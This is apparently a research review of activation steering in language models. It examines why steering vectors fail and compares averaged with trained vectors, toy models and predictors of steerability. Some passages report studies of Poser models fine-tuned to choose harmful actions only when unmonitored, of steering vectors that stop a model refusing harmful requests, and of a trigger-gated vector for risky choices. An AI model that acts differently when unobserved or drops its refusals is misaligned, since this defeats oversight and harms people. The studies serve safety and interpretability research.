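Wrong labels in the test questions are a separate problem, because a question whose label is reversed counts as anti-steerable when steering succeeds. If 10% of the labels were reversed, roughly 10% of the questions would appear anti-steerable even with a perfect vector.

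### Seven prompt types, one pattern of failure

If the way of eliciting a behaviour biased the steering vector, eliciting it differently should change the bias and make steering fail on different behaviours. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types, so their results can be used to check this. Three of the types combine a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples or both, and their vectors have cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other. Among the types without a filled-in answer, the range is 0.32 to 0.44. A plausible reason for the gap between the two groups is that a model does something different when it is about to write the answer than when it has just read it.

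Braun reports that datasets that are easy or hard to steer with one prompt type tend to be so with all seven, and that between 29% and 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way with each type. This makes it unlikely that a particular prompt format causes the failures. All seven formats could still share a bias, since they use the same questions and labels, and the researchers tested every vector on the same plain prompts.

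Braun interprets the vectors as alternative linear approximations of one nonlinear target. A simpler possible explanation is that every vector contains the same useful part b plus a part specific to its prompt type, and that the specific parts have no effect on the later layers. If two such vectors have equal length, and their specific parts are perpendicular to b and to each other, a cosine of 0.07 means that b accounts for 7% of each vector's squared length, so b is 26% as long as each vector. Both vectors would then steer equally well through b, without any nonlinearity. Different directions with similar effects are therefore weak evidence about how the model encodes the behaviour.

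### Training a constant vector on the output

Checking for biases one at a time cannot show that none remain. An optimised constant vector avoids this problem because its training does not use the average activation difference. The researcher keeps the model fixed, adds a vector v at the chosen layer, and adjusts v by gradient descent until the model gives the target answers. A letter bias, for example, would raise the training loss on half of the prompts, so training removes it.

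For small pushes, the average effect of v over a set of prompts is ḡ · v, where ḡ is the average readout. Training a vector of fixed length therefore leads to the direction of ḡ, which has the largest average effect. Difference in means instead estimates the average of δ, the change that turns the concept on, and that average can point in a different direction. If δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 3) on every prompt, adding δ raises the logit difference by 1. The best vector of the same length, (0.32, 0.95), raises it by 3.16 and has a cosine of only 0.32 with δ.

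The researcher must test the vector on new prompts. If there are fewer training prompts than dimensions and their readouts gᵢ are linearly independent, the equations gᵢ · v = 1 have a common solution, so to first order some vector v raises the logit difference by the same amount on every training prompt. With 250 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, success on the training set is therefore almost no evidence that the vector works on new prompts.

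| Trained vector on training prompts | Trained vector on held-out prompts | What follows if the difference in means fails |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Some constant vector works, so the fault lay in estimation |
| Works | Fails | Too few or too narrow training prompts, or no constant vector that covers them all |
| Fails | Fails | Inadequate training, or no constant vector that works |

Inadequate training can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that no constant vector works. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists scores, some from earlier papers, for vectors trained to reproduce responses that express a concept. The scores range from 0 to 2 and combine how well a response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Vectors trained with the steering strength fixed at 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B. Vectors trained with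 the same objective but with different strengths sampled during training scored 0.663 and 0.788.

One control is to train a more flexible intervention on the same data. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared LoRA with one trained constant vector per layer in OLMo-2-7B at several stages of pretraining. LoRA trains small changes to the weights, so what it adds to the activations can depend on the prompt. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model answer in at least 40 of 42 writing systems, while the constant vectors managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vectors managed 38 to 41. LoRA's early success showed that the data were good enough to teach the behaviour, so the data are unlikely to explain why the constant vectors failed at that stage.

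### Trained and averaged vectors on the same concepts

Most direct comparisons use *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model writes responses with and without each concept, and researchers use these to build vectors and test how well the vectors detect the concept or steer towards it. In the scores listed in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, difference in means scores less than half as high as properly trained vectors added to the same single layer. Gröger and colleagues find a larger gap, but their trained vectors act at every layer.

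| Comparison | Averaged vector | Trained constant vector | Layers with a trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma 2 2B (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*) | 0.297 | 0.663–0.769 | One |
| AxBench, Gemma 2 9B (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*) | 0.322 | 0.788–0.892 | One |
| AxBench, Gemma 2 2B (Gröger and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.87 | All |
| Nine behaviours, 18 models (Gröger and colleagues) | 0.17 (best of three methods) | 0.68 | All |

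The last row gives the average score for showing the target behaviour on 800 new instructions, after the researchers had chosen the strength on 200 others. The results differ widely between behaviours. On four traits, such as answering in a given language or persona, the trained vectors scored 0.45 and the best averaged ones 0.20. On three simple transformations, such as returning the last word of the input, the scores were 0.87 and 0.10. The remaining two behaviours use an arbitrary cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which the model could not have known beforehand, and the scores were 0.83 and 0.23. The model cannot have had a concept direction for an arbitrary table that the averages failed to find, so the trained vectors must have stored something new. The much smaller gap on the traits is therefore the better guide to how much estimation error lowers the score.

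For the AxBench concepts, the single-layer results show that much of the weakness of difference in means comes from estimation error. Some of that error may be sampling noise, because each concept has only 72 training examples. The scores are averages, so a trained vector could double the average effect and still move a minority of prompts the wrong way. The scores also don't show whether training would fix the behaviours for which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on half of Braun's test inputs.

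*AxBench* provides many examples of the target output for each concept, whereas *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trains vectors on just one. Its first test case is Poser, a collection of models that includes some fine-tuned to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Poser's creators had tried contrastive activation addition using only prompts on which the models behave well, but both adding and subtracting their vector led to harmful choices. A vector trained on one well-behaved prompt did much better in one of these models. Adding it produced the harmful choice on 93.4% of the prompts that normally get a benign answer, and subtracting it produced the benign choice on 83.4% of those that normally get a harmful answer. A constant vector could therefore control the behaviour in both directions. The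 averaged vector failed to do so, probably because its pairs contained no harmful choices.

To first order, training on one prompt yields a vector along that prompt's readout g₁, and the vector's effect on prompt i is proportional to gᵢ · g₁. Generalisation from a single prompt is therefore striking, because the vector can work widely only if the readouts on most prompts point in roughly the same direction as g₁.

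The choice of training prompt mattered a lot, however, and the Poser figures are for the best vector tested. In a second test, 24 vectors were each trained on a single prompt to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests. The best made the model comply with 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. A single failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that no constant vector works. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checking a vector on a few validation prompts before the final test was enough to find one that reached 93.1%.

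### Different vectors with the same effect

A trained steering vector can work without resembling one computed by averaging activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where a model learns a fact from indirect evidence. In one task, Gemma 3 12B is given the distances from "City 12345" to various known cities and later has to name the city. Adding a trained vector at the codename enabled the model to do this. The researchers also computed a vector by averaging activations over many uses of the real name and subtracting the activation at the codename. In early layers this averaged vector also worked well, but its cosine similarity with the trained one was very low. In a similar task with numerical functions, a trained vector was no closer to the average for its own function than to the averages for other functions.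 Five training runs that differed only in their random seed also produced vectors with low similarity to each other.

We should expect low similarity of this kind when a test has fewer prompts than the activation has dimensions. For a logit difference, the readout on each prompt is one vector. Any change to v that is perpendicular to every readout leaves the first-order effect on every prompt unchanged. With 500 test prompts and 4,096 dimensions, such changes can lie in a space of at least 3,596 dimensions. A vector whose perpendicular part is three times as long as its useful part has a cosine of only 0.32 with the useful part, but could still steer as well as the useful part alone at the same strength.

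*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the argument for all output logits at once. The matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation has a null space, and adding a vector from it does not change the output to first order. The paper tests this by adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It measures the change in Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. The average change was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

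This experiment supports the conclusion less strongly than the argument does. The added vectors had length 1, so adding one to a steering vector of length 10 would turn it by less than six degrees. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any given readout, so its effect would be small even if the null space were empty.

A second experiment compares the mean-difference vector with the first principal component. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than 0.25 on the same scale. This seems to conflict with Im and Li, who found large differences between the two methods. However, two vectors that both do very little would also have similar effects, so the comparison is only informative alongside each vector's effect relative to the unsteered model. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, which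 makes it hard to see why adding one that points partly away from the mean difference should strengthen the same trait.

Gröger and colleagues tested more directly how much error in direction steering tolerates, by rotating vectors that were known to work. Across nine behaviours, the vectors kept at least 90% of their gain when rotated by up to 34 degrees (a cosine of 0.83), and half of it at 50 degrees (0.64). When a trait's vector was rotated towards another trait's vector, it kept 90% of its gain only up to 13 degrees (0.97), and half up to 26 degrees (0.90). A vector with a cosine of 0.9 to a successful one can therefore lose almost none of the effect or half of it, depending on where the rest of the vector points. Cosine similarity to a reference is thus a poor measure of a vector's quality, and the effect on held-out prompts is a much better one.

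Non-identifiability undermines the claim that training has found the concept's own direction, though some constant vector can still work without being unique. Results on detection also count against that claim, because the best direction for changing the output is apparently not the best one for detecting the concept in the input. In the scores from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, vectors trained on preferences between responses steer better than those trained with an ordinary language-modelling loss. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), however, found the language-modelling vectors better at detecting whether a concept is present in the input.

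A constant vector can work because the later layers respond to it differently in different contexts. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector to the last token every time, and the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so it has an effect only if the prompt contains the trigger.

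## Geometric predictors of steerability and toy models with known features

Researchers can use the contrastive pairs alone to partly predict how well a behaviour will respond to steering. One predictor is directional agreement among the pairs. Braun takes it as a sign of how linearly the model encodes the behaviour, while Bhattarai and Alhanai take it as a sign of how well the average recovers a true direction.

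Braun acknowledges that this evidence is correlational and that proving a cause would require control over a model's internal representations, which is not yet possible. In a toy model, researchers have that control because they define the representation themselves.

### Statistics that predict steerability

Braun tested directional agreement and a second statistic, *separability*. To compute it, he projected every activation onto the line through the positive and negative means. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the projected values of the two classes, their separability is

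d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻))).

d′ is the distance between the means in units of standard deviation. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 62% at d′ = 1 and by 5% at d′ = 4. Across the 36 datasets, both d′ and directional agreement correlated significantly with the average steering effect and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. The projections formed two tight clusters in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

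Bhattarai and Alhanai use a signal-to-noise ratio,

R = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where Tr Σ is the total variance of the activations in one class. It differs from d′ in counting variance in every direction, not only along v. They computed it for six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families and for 38 datasets: 26 on personality and opinions, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. Each combination of dataset and layer gave one data point.

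The ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76 overall, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The ratio's correlation was 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, which leaves only differences between layers, and also 0.74 after controlling for the layer. More elaborate descriptions of the activations did worse. For example, the intrinsic dimension of the activation differences reached only 0.16 to 0.39.

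Part of the correlation comes from the vector's length. Both studies add the vector without normalizing it, so a longer vector has a larger effect at the same strength, and the squared length is also the numerator of R. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the 26 personality and opinion datasets. The numerator alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The full ratio correlated with steerability at 0.58 or higher in all six models, so length does not explain the whole correlation. Length also cannot explain why agreement predicts the share of anti-steerable inputs, because to first order a longer vector changes the size of each effect but not its sign.

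Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering performance across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so if the true correlation were 0.76, they would be unlikely to miss it by chance.

However, they measured both separation and performance differently. Their separation is a raw difference, not divided by any variance, and they describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. For performance, they graded how strongly the steered text expresses the trait, not how much it changed from the unsteered model. A trait that the model shows anyway therefore scores well even if steering adds nothing. Their result is a good reason not to rely on raw separation, but it is only weak evidence about R or d′.

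Other predictors have done badly in larger samples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task, on 12 tasks and six models. Earlier work had reported a negative correlation between cosine similarity and how well a vector transfers from one prompt template to another. In the 2026 study, the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13 over 4,032 template pairs.

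The same paper's results conflict with those of Billa, who found that steering works better where the logit lens already ranks the right answer first. Function vectors often succeeded where the logit lens did not decode the right answer at any layer. The opposite, where the logit lens decoded the right answer but function vectors failed, occurred in only 3 of 72 cases.

### Why scattered differences have several explanations

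Braun infers that if different pairs give activation differences in many directions for the same behaviour, no constant shift can approximate the change the model needs, so the behaviour requires a nonlinear or higher-rank intervention. The weak step is the assumption that the whole activation difference is due to the behaviour.

Answer letters show how much this matters. Let each activation difference again be the behaviour component b plus or minus the letter component ℓ. With balanced letters and ℓ perpendicular to b, the directional agreement is

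c = ‖b‖ / √(‖b‖² + ‖ℓ‖²).

If ℓ is 1.7 times as long as b, c is 0.5, and if it is 3.9 times as long, c is 0.25. These values span most of the range in Braun's datasets, even though the model in this example encodes the behaviour in exactly one direction. A researcher can check whether the letter causes the scatter by computing agreement separately for pairs with target A and pairs with target B. If it does, agreement will be high within each group.

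The prompt types in Braun's thesis provide better evidence because they vary the agreement while keeping the behaviour the same. When opposing instructions elicited the behaviour and the prompt contained no filled-in answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector in most datasets. The sample-size formula puts c at about 0.7 or higher for these prompts, compared with 0.5 or less for pairs that differ only in the answer, but the instruction vectors steered no better.

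Low agreement is therefore at least partly a property of the pairs, so it is risky to infer from it how the model encodes the behaviour. High agreement doesn't prove that the direction is good either. The same instructions probably recur across a dataset's pairs, so their other effects on the activations would recur too.

Braun also looked for other directions that separate the classes, using logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which accounts for the shape of each cluster. Along these directions, even the least steerable datasets separated with little or no overlap. This does not establish that the difference in means misses a good linear direction, because he fitted the directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured separation on the same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly,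 even if the labels are random. A proper test would measure separation on held-out activations.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose that every concept has a fixed direction but that these directions overlap. In their account, moving from an ordinary output to a fluent one that expresses the target concept changes many concepts at once, in proportions that differ from input to input. This would explain the variation between inputs without nonlinear encoding or a badly estimated vector.

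A vector averaged over many inputs deviates from the ideal change for any one input. The deviation helps if it adds more of the target concept than of the competing ones. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the target. Gao and colleagues argue that the total change for an input is enough to estimate the size of the deviation but not to tell whether it helps, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same total.

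This would produce low directional agreement even though δ, the change that turns the concept on, is constant. They argue that overlap is unavoidable because a space with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. This is weak support for large effects, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Large effects would need many small overlaps to add up, or concepts that the model places close together. Their theory also uses an idealised space in which each point corresponds to one output, so it does not model how later layers respond to the steered activation.

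### A toy model with one true direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations to find out what their predictors track. These activations exhibit *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The experiment has four steps.

1. They choose unit vectors v₀, v₁, …, vₘ in d dimensions, such that the dot product of any two is at most ε in absolute value. The target concept is v₀ and the others are noise features.
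2. They generate each activation as x = αv₀ + Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ, where only k randomly chosen βᵢ are nonzero. (Here α is the amount of the concept in the activation, not the steering strength.)
3. They draw α from a normal distribution centred on 3 + Δ/2 for positive examples and on 3 − Δ/2 for negative ones. The nonzero βᵢ come from a normal distribution centred on 3 in both classes, so the gap Δ is the only systematic difference between them.
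4. They compute v from 400 pairs and measure the *recovery* π = (v · v₀)/‖v‖, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction.

They varied d from 512 to 5,120, the number of features per dimension from 1 to 100, ε from 0.04 to 0.24, k from 20 to 120 and Δ from 0.2 to 1.8 across 6,000 runs. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Statistic | Recovery π | Active noise features k | Maximum overlap ε |
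|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Directional agreement | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

Manifold capacity is higher when the two classes remain separable after random projection to fewer dimensions. The ratio correlated just as strongly with recovery within single configurations, with a median correlation of 0.92. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that steering works to the extent that v approximates the true direction, and as evidence against explanations based on sparsity or overlap.

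The sample-size formula shows why the correlation is so high. With unlimited pairs, v would equal Δv₀, because the noise features are equally common in both classes. Each class has a total variance of roughly 12k, provided that overlaps are as often positive as negative. The ratio is then about Δ²/(24k), and with 400 pairs

π ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(400R)) ≈ 1 / √(1 + 0.06k/Δ²).

Since every run uses 400 pairs, R determines π almost completely. Chance variation keeps the correlation below 1, especially for the smallest gaps. The experiment therefore confirms that the ratio measures sampling noise when the sample size is fixed. This is a property of averages that would hold regardless of how a language model encodes its behaviours.

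The weak correlation with k depends on the chosen values. In the formula, R is proportional to Δ²/k. Across the runs, Δ² varies by a factor of 81 and k by a factor of only 6, so most of the variation in R comes from Δ. If Δ were constant and large enough to stand out from the noise, the rank correlation with k would be close to −1. The near-zero correlation with ε also follows from the construction, because noise features that overlap with v₀ cannot shift the average difference if they are equally common on both sides.

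Real pairs may not have this balance. If a noise feature v₁, perpendicular to v₀, is stronger in the positive examples by 2Δ, the vector converges to Δv₀ + 2Δv₁, and π levels off at 0.45 however many pairs the researcher adds. But ‖v‖² is five times as large as it would be without the bias, so this kind of bias raises the signal-to-noise ratio (here fivefold) while lowering recovery.

The toy pairs are also much noisier than real ones. Even in the best case, with Δ = 1.8 and k = 20, the formula gives a directional agreement of only 0.08. Across the grid, it predicts recoveries from about 0.07 to 0.85. For most of Braun's datasets, the 250-pair vectors have a cosine of about 0.95 or more with their limit. Sampling noise therefore varies widely in the toy model but very little between these real behaviours. Unless Bhattarai and Alhanai's datasets are far noisier than Braun's, sampling noise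 cannot be the main reason the ratio predicts steerability in language models. Differences in bias might be the main reason, but the toy model doesn't include them.

The toy model involves no steering. It assumes a linear encoding, with the same v₀ in every activation, and has no later layers that could respond differently in different contexts. Nonlinear encoding and contextual readout therefore cannot occur in it, so the experiment is not evidence against either.

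### Planting three faults in the same model

Adding an output to this generator lets us introduce each of the three causes deliberately and see which tests tell them apart. The following is a worked design, not a reported experiment.

Suppose the concept change has length 1 and the later layers consist of a readout vector g, also of length 1, which can differ between prompts. If we rescale every steering vector v to length 1 and apply it with strength 1, its effect on a prompt is g · v, which is at most 1.

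In the estimation-error case, the concept and the readout lie along v₀ on every prompt. The researcher has only ten pairs, with so much unrelated noise that their true agreement is 0.1. The resulting vector has a cosine of 0.30 with v₀, so the effect is about +0.30 on every prompt. The small sample inflates the measured agreement to 0.33.

In the contextual readout case, the concept still lies along v₀, and the researcher has 500 pairs with an agreement of 0.30. On 35% of prompts, an earlier token flips the readout from v₀ to −v₀. The estimated vector almost exactly matches v₀, but its effect is about +1 on 65% of prompts and −1 on the rest, so the average is again 0.30.

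With nonlinear encoding, the concept's value is a position on a circle in the plane of v₀ and v₁. Steering is meant to move the answer a quarter turn forward, so the required change δ points in a different direction for each starting value. If the starting values are spread evenly over three-quarters of the circle, there is no other noise, and the readout on each prompt points along that prompt's δ, then the angle φ between δ and the average direction ranges evenly from −135° to 135°. The effect on a prompt is cos φ, which averages 0.30 and is negative for the third of prompts where φ is more than 90° either way. Directional agreement is the average of the same cosine, so it is also 0.30.

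All three cases therefore have an agreement and an average effect of about 0.3. On a scatter plot of steerability against agreement, they would be practically the same point. Other tests separate them:

| Planted fault | Average effect with 10, 100 and 500 pairs | Measured agreement with 10 and 500 pairs | Optimised constant vector of length 1 | Agreement among pairs from the same context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
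| Few samples | 0.30, 0.71, 0.91 | 0.33, 0.11 | +1 on every prompt | 0.1 |
| Context-gated readout | about 0.2, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.30 on average, 35% reversed | 0.3 |
| Concept on a circle | about 0.2, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.30 on average, 33% reversed | Near 1 |

(The last column assumes enough pairs in each context to make the inflation from small samples negligible.)

With few samples, measured agreement falls from 0.33 to 0.11 as the researcher adds pairs, while the steering effect triples. Small samples inflate agreement, so its values are comparable only between datasets of the same size or after correcting for the inflation. A researcher can detect this fault with either the sample-size curve or the optimised vector, but neither distinguishes the gated readout from the circle, because in both cases the average effect levels off at 0.30 and training cannot improve on it.

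Sorting the pairs by context distinguishes the circle from the gate. On the circle, pairs with nearly the same starting value have nearly the same activation difference, so agreement within each group is close to 1 and the group's own vector steers that group well. With the gate, sorting leaves the agreement at 0.3 and the direction at v₀, and the groups differ only in the sign of the effect.

The result for the optimised vector depends on where the gate's input comes from. In the table, the gate depends on an earlier token, which a vector added at the last token cannot change. If the gate instead depends on a feature v₂ in the steered activation, training can find a vector that pushes along v₀ and against v₂. This vector closes the gate and, if it is long enough, can work on every prompt. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the original vector had only been badly estimated. The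 optimised vector's success shows only that some constant vector works, and it may work by disabling the part of the model that caused the reversals.

### Trained toy networks and larger synthetic models

In a generator like this one, the researcher chooses both the encoding and the readout, whereas a trained network learns its own. In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) compared steering methods in a toy network that assigns several labels to each input. They made steering harder by packing the features more densely into the activation, steering more attributes at once, and giving the steered attribute more possible values. Fixed steering vectors performed worse as the task became more complex. More flexible methods, which also project the activation, lost performance only when data were scarce. With little data, however, the fixed vectors usually outperformed them at every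 level of complexity.

A constant vector can be inadequate when an attribute has more than two values. Suppose a network represents three values as the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle. The shift from A to C is then 60 degrees apart from the shift from B to C. A large enough push towards C will make a linear classifier choose C from either starting point, but the activation will end up outside the triangle. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the rest of the network processes such activations.

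*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* is consistent with this account. It uses the same kind of classification task and includes an example in which adding the same fixed vector to every activation is not enough. Its alternative, LoReSt, adds a vector that depends linearly on the current activation. LoReSt did better than fixed vectors when activations had to stay within a constrained space and when steering required a more complex transformation. It needed more data on easy tasks.

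These studies suggest that when a flexible method loses to a constant vector in a language model, the loss is weak evidence that the encoding is linear, because the flexible method may have had too little data. They do not show how often language models have representations that need a flexible method. Both setups contain only categorical features, so neither covers a concept that varies continuously around a circle, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger also note that theirs does not model superposition.

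Larger synthetic models have been built to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break activations down into their component features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from features that overlap, correlate with each other and form hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the version with 16,384 features, whose directions are random unit vectors.

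This benchmark could supply the bias missing from Bhattarai and Alhanai's toy model. A researcher could pick one feature as the target and build pairs according to whether it is active. Any feature that tends to occur with the target would then enter the steering vector. Because the true directions are available, the researcher could calculate exactly how much of the error is bias and how much is sampling noise. They could also test whether the signal-to-noise ratio still predicts recovery when the noise features are unbalanced. But each feature is a single fixed direction, so the benchmark cannot represent a concept on a circle, and the researcher would have to add a context-gated readout by hand.

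How far such results carry over to real models depends on whether the synthetic model reproduces their behavior. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this for autoencoders and found that their benchmark reproduces several failures seen in language models, such as autoencoders that reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. A synthetic model of steering would similarly need to reproduce both the correlation between agreement and steerability and the distribution of steering effects across individual inputs.

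The planted faults produce different distributions of effects. The gate produces two clusters with opposite signs, as Tan and colleagues found in some datasets, whereas the circle produces a continuous range from +1 to −0.71. Answer letters can also cause two clusters, so the clusters alone do not prove that there is a gate.

A small network trained on a cyclic task, such as adding hours on a clock, would be a more natural test case for nonlinear encoding, because its later layers would have learned to use whatever representation the earlier ones produce. The researcher would first have to confirm that the network uses a circular encoding, since training on the task does not guarantee one.

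## Testing whether the same direction is read differently in different contexts

In the planted gate example, the concept had the same direction on every prompt, but its effect on the output reversed on about a third of them. A researcher can test for this in a real model by keeping the steering vector and its length fixed, changing the prompt, and comparing the effects. If the effect changes size or sign while the activation differences keep their direction, the later layers cause the change.

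### Predicting each effect from the gradient

For a small push, the effect on a prompt should be αg(h)·v. The test compares this prediction with the measured effect:

1. Build a separate vector from the contrastive pairs in each context and measure the cosine similarities between these vectors, corrected for sampling noise. High values mean that δ, the change that turns the concept on, has kept its direction.
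2. Compute the readout g(h) on each prompt with one backward pass through the model, and take its dot product with the fixed vector v.
3. Add αv at several strengths and measure the change in the logit difference.

Any smooth function follows its gradient over a short enough distance, so agreement at tiny strengths proves little. It is more informative to measure how much g(h)·v varies between prompts and the strength at which the prediction fails. Variation alone does not establish contextual readout, because the readout can also flip under nonlinear encoding. The researcher therefore still needs the separate vectors from step 1.

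Two other things can look like a contextual readout. One is a stray component of v along an axis where the readout changes sign. The other is a change in the answer words, which changes the gradient of the logit difference because that difference is between two particular answers.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested the prediction at the strengths that steering needs in practice. It used function vectors to make Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish. The prompts contained ten worked examples with their answers shuffled, so the task was hard to infer. The score is how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from copying in, at every remaining layer, the activations of a prompt with unshuffled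 answers.

The function vectors scored 0.544 in Qwen and 0.824 in Llama. After the researchers removed the component that should matter according to the gradient, the scores were almost unchanged, at 0.545 and 0.796. A nearly perpendicular vector with the same predicted effect scored only 0.097 in Qwen and −0.137 in Llama. The gradient at the unsteered activation was therefore almost useless for predicting the scores.

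Shih and colleagues call this test inconclusive because rounding made the vectors' lengths differ by about one part in ten thousand, which exceeded the limit they had set beforehand. That mismatch seems too small to explain the large gap. A more likely cause is the length of the function vectors, which were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical activation difference between a shuffled and a correct prompt. The readout could change a lot over that distance, so tests at such strengths require the path-averaged gradient.

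### A vector whose effect depends on unequal readouts

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) works out the algebra for a case where a vector can help the model choose correctly only if the readout differs between prompts. Each prompt gives two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and asks about one of the two people. Shu steers along a direction that tracks whether the two colours match. This direction is mostly the same whichever person the question is about. The shared part makes up 82% to 94% of its squared length in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

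Consider the four prompts in which the colours differ. The researcher adds the same vector to all of them and measures the logit of answer 1 minus the logit of answer 0. Answer 1 is correct on two prompts and answer 0 on the other two. If g·v is the same everywhere, the push helps the correct answer on two prompts and hurts it equally on the others. The average lead of the correct answer changes, per unit of v, by

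½ (mean g·v where answer 1 is correct − mean g·v where answer 0 is correct),

which is zero for a constant readout. Any consistent change in the lead is therefore proof that the readout varies.

Shu found a positive slope of 0.0052 in Qwen and a negative slope of −0.0074 in Llama, both clearly different from zero, while the slope in GPT-2 was about zero. Holding the model's final normalisation constant did not change the signs. Shu also split the slope by path through the later layers. In Llama, paths through only selected late attention layers contributed −0.0127, and paths that also passed through selected feed-forward layers contributed +0.0060. When a readout sums larger opposing terms, a modest change in context could reverse its sign.

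Shu also found that the same vector at the same strength raised the lead by 0.0030 in one set of Qwen prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 in another. However, the answers were orange and purple in the first set and red and blue in the second, so the logit difference being measured changed along with the prompt. The effects are also about a thousandth the size of those in Braun's most steerable datasets, where steering produced shifts of two or three logits. The experiment shows that readouts vary between prompts, but not that they vary enough to cause the reversals in those datasets.

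### Moving vectors between settings

Researchers can also look for contextual readout without computing gradients. They build one vector in each of several settings, apply every vector in every setting, and record the effects in a grid whose rows are the vectors and whose columns are the settings where they apply them. To first order, the vector from setting i has an effect of αḡⱼ·vᵢ in setting j, where ḡⱼ is the average readout in setting j.

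| Cause | Pattern in the grid |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | Some rows are low: a bad vector works poorly everywhere |
| Contextual readout | Columns differ: every vector works in some settings and fails in others |
| Nonlinear encoding | The diagonal is high: each setting responds best to its own vector |

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) measured such grids in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor supported a wrong answer, and they tried to steer the model to mention the cue in its written reasoning. They built vectors for four cues on one set of questions, and for one cue on three sets.

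In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from another setting worked about as well as the setting's own, but the effect of steering varied widely between settings. Steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on a set of hard science questions. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from the two question sets where steering had no effect still worked on the science questions. The method of building the vector also made little difference. On MMLU, two kinds of averaged vector and two kinds of trained vector all raised the share in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 points.

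This is the column pattern, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the differences between settings. It is less clear whether the settings share the same encoding. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The fourth, from the reasoning puzzles, pointed in a different direction but still worked on the other questions.

The measure is also a yes-or-no judgement, so the same steering could change more responses in a setting where many of them are close to the threshold. Lack of room for change does not explain the weak effect on the science questions, where the unsteered model mentioned the cue 47% of the time across all four cues, compared with 62% on MMLU for the professor cue. Nguyen and colleagues also report net changes, which can be near zero even when steering changes many responses. In several cases, many responses started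 mentioning the cue and a similar number stopped. Repeating the grid with logit differences would address both problems.

### Alignment with the output matrix

Billa's logit lens applies the output matrix at an earlier layer instead of computing the gradient. This in effect replaces g(h) with the difference between the matrix's rows for the two answers, which is the same for every prompt. The logit lens can therefore help predict whether a concept can be steered on average, but not whether the later layers respond differently in different contexts.

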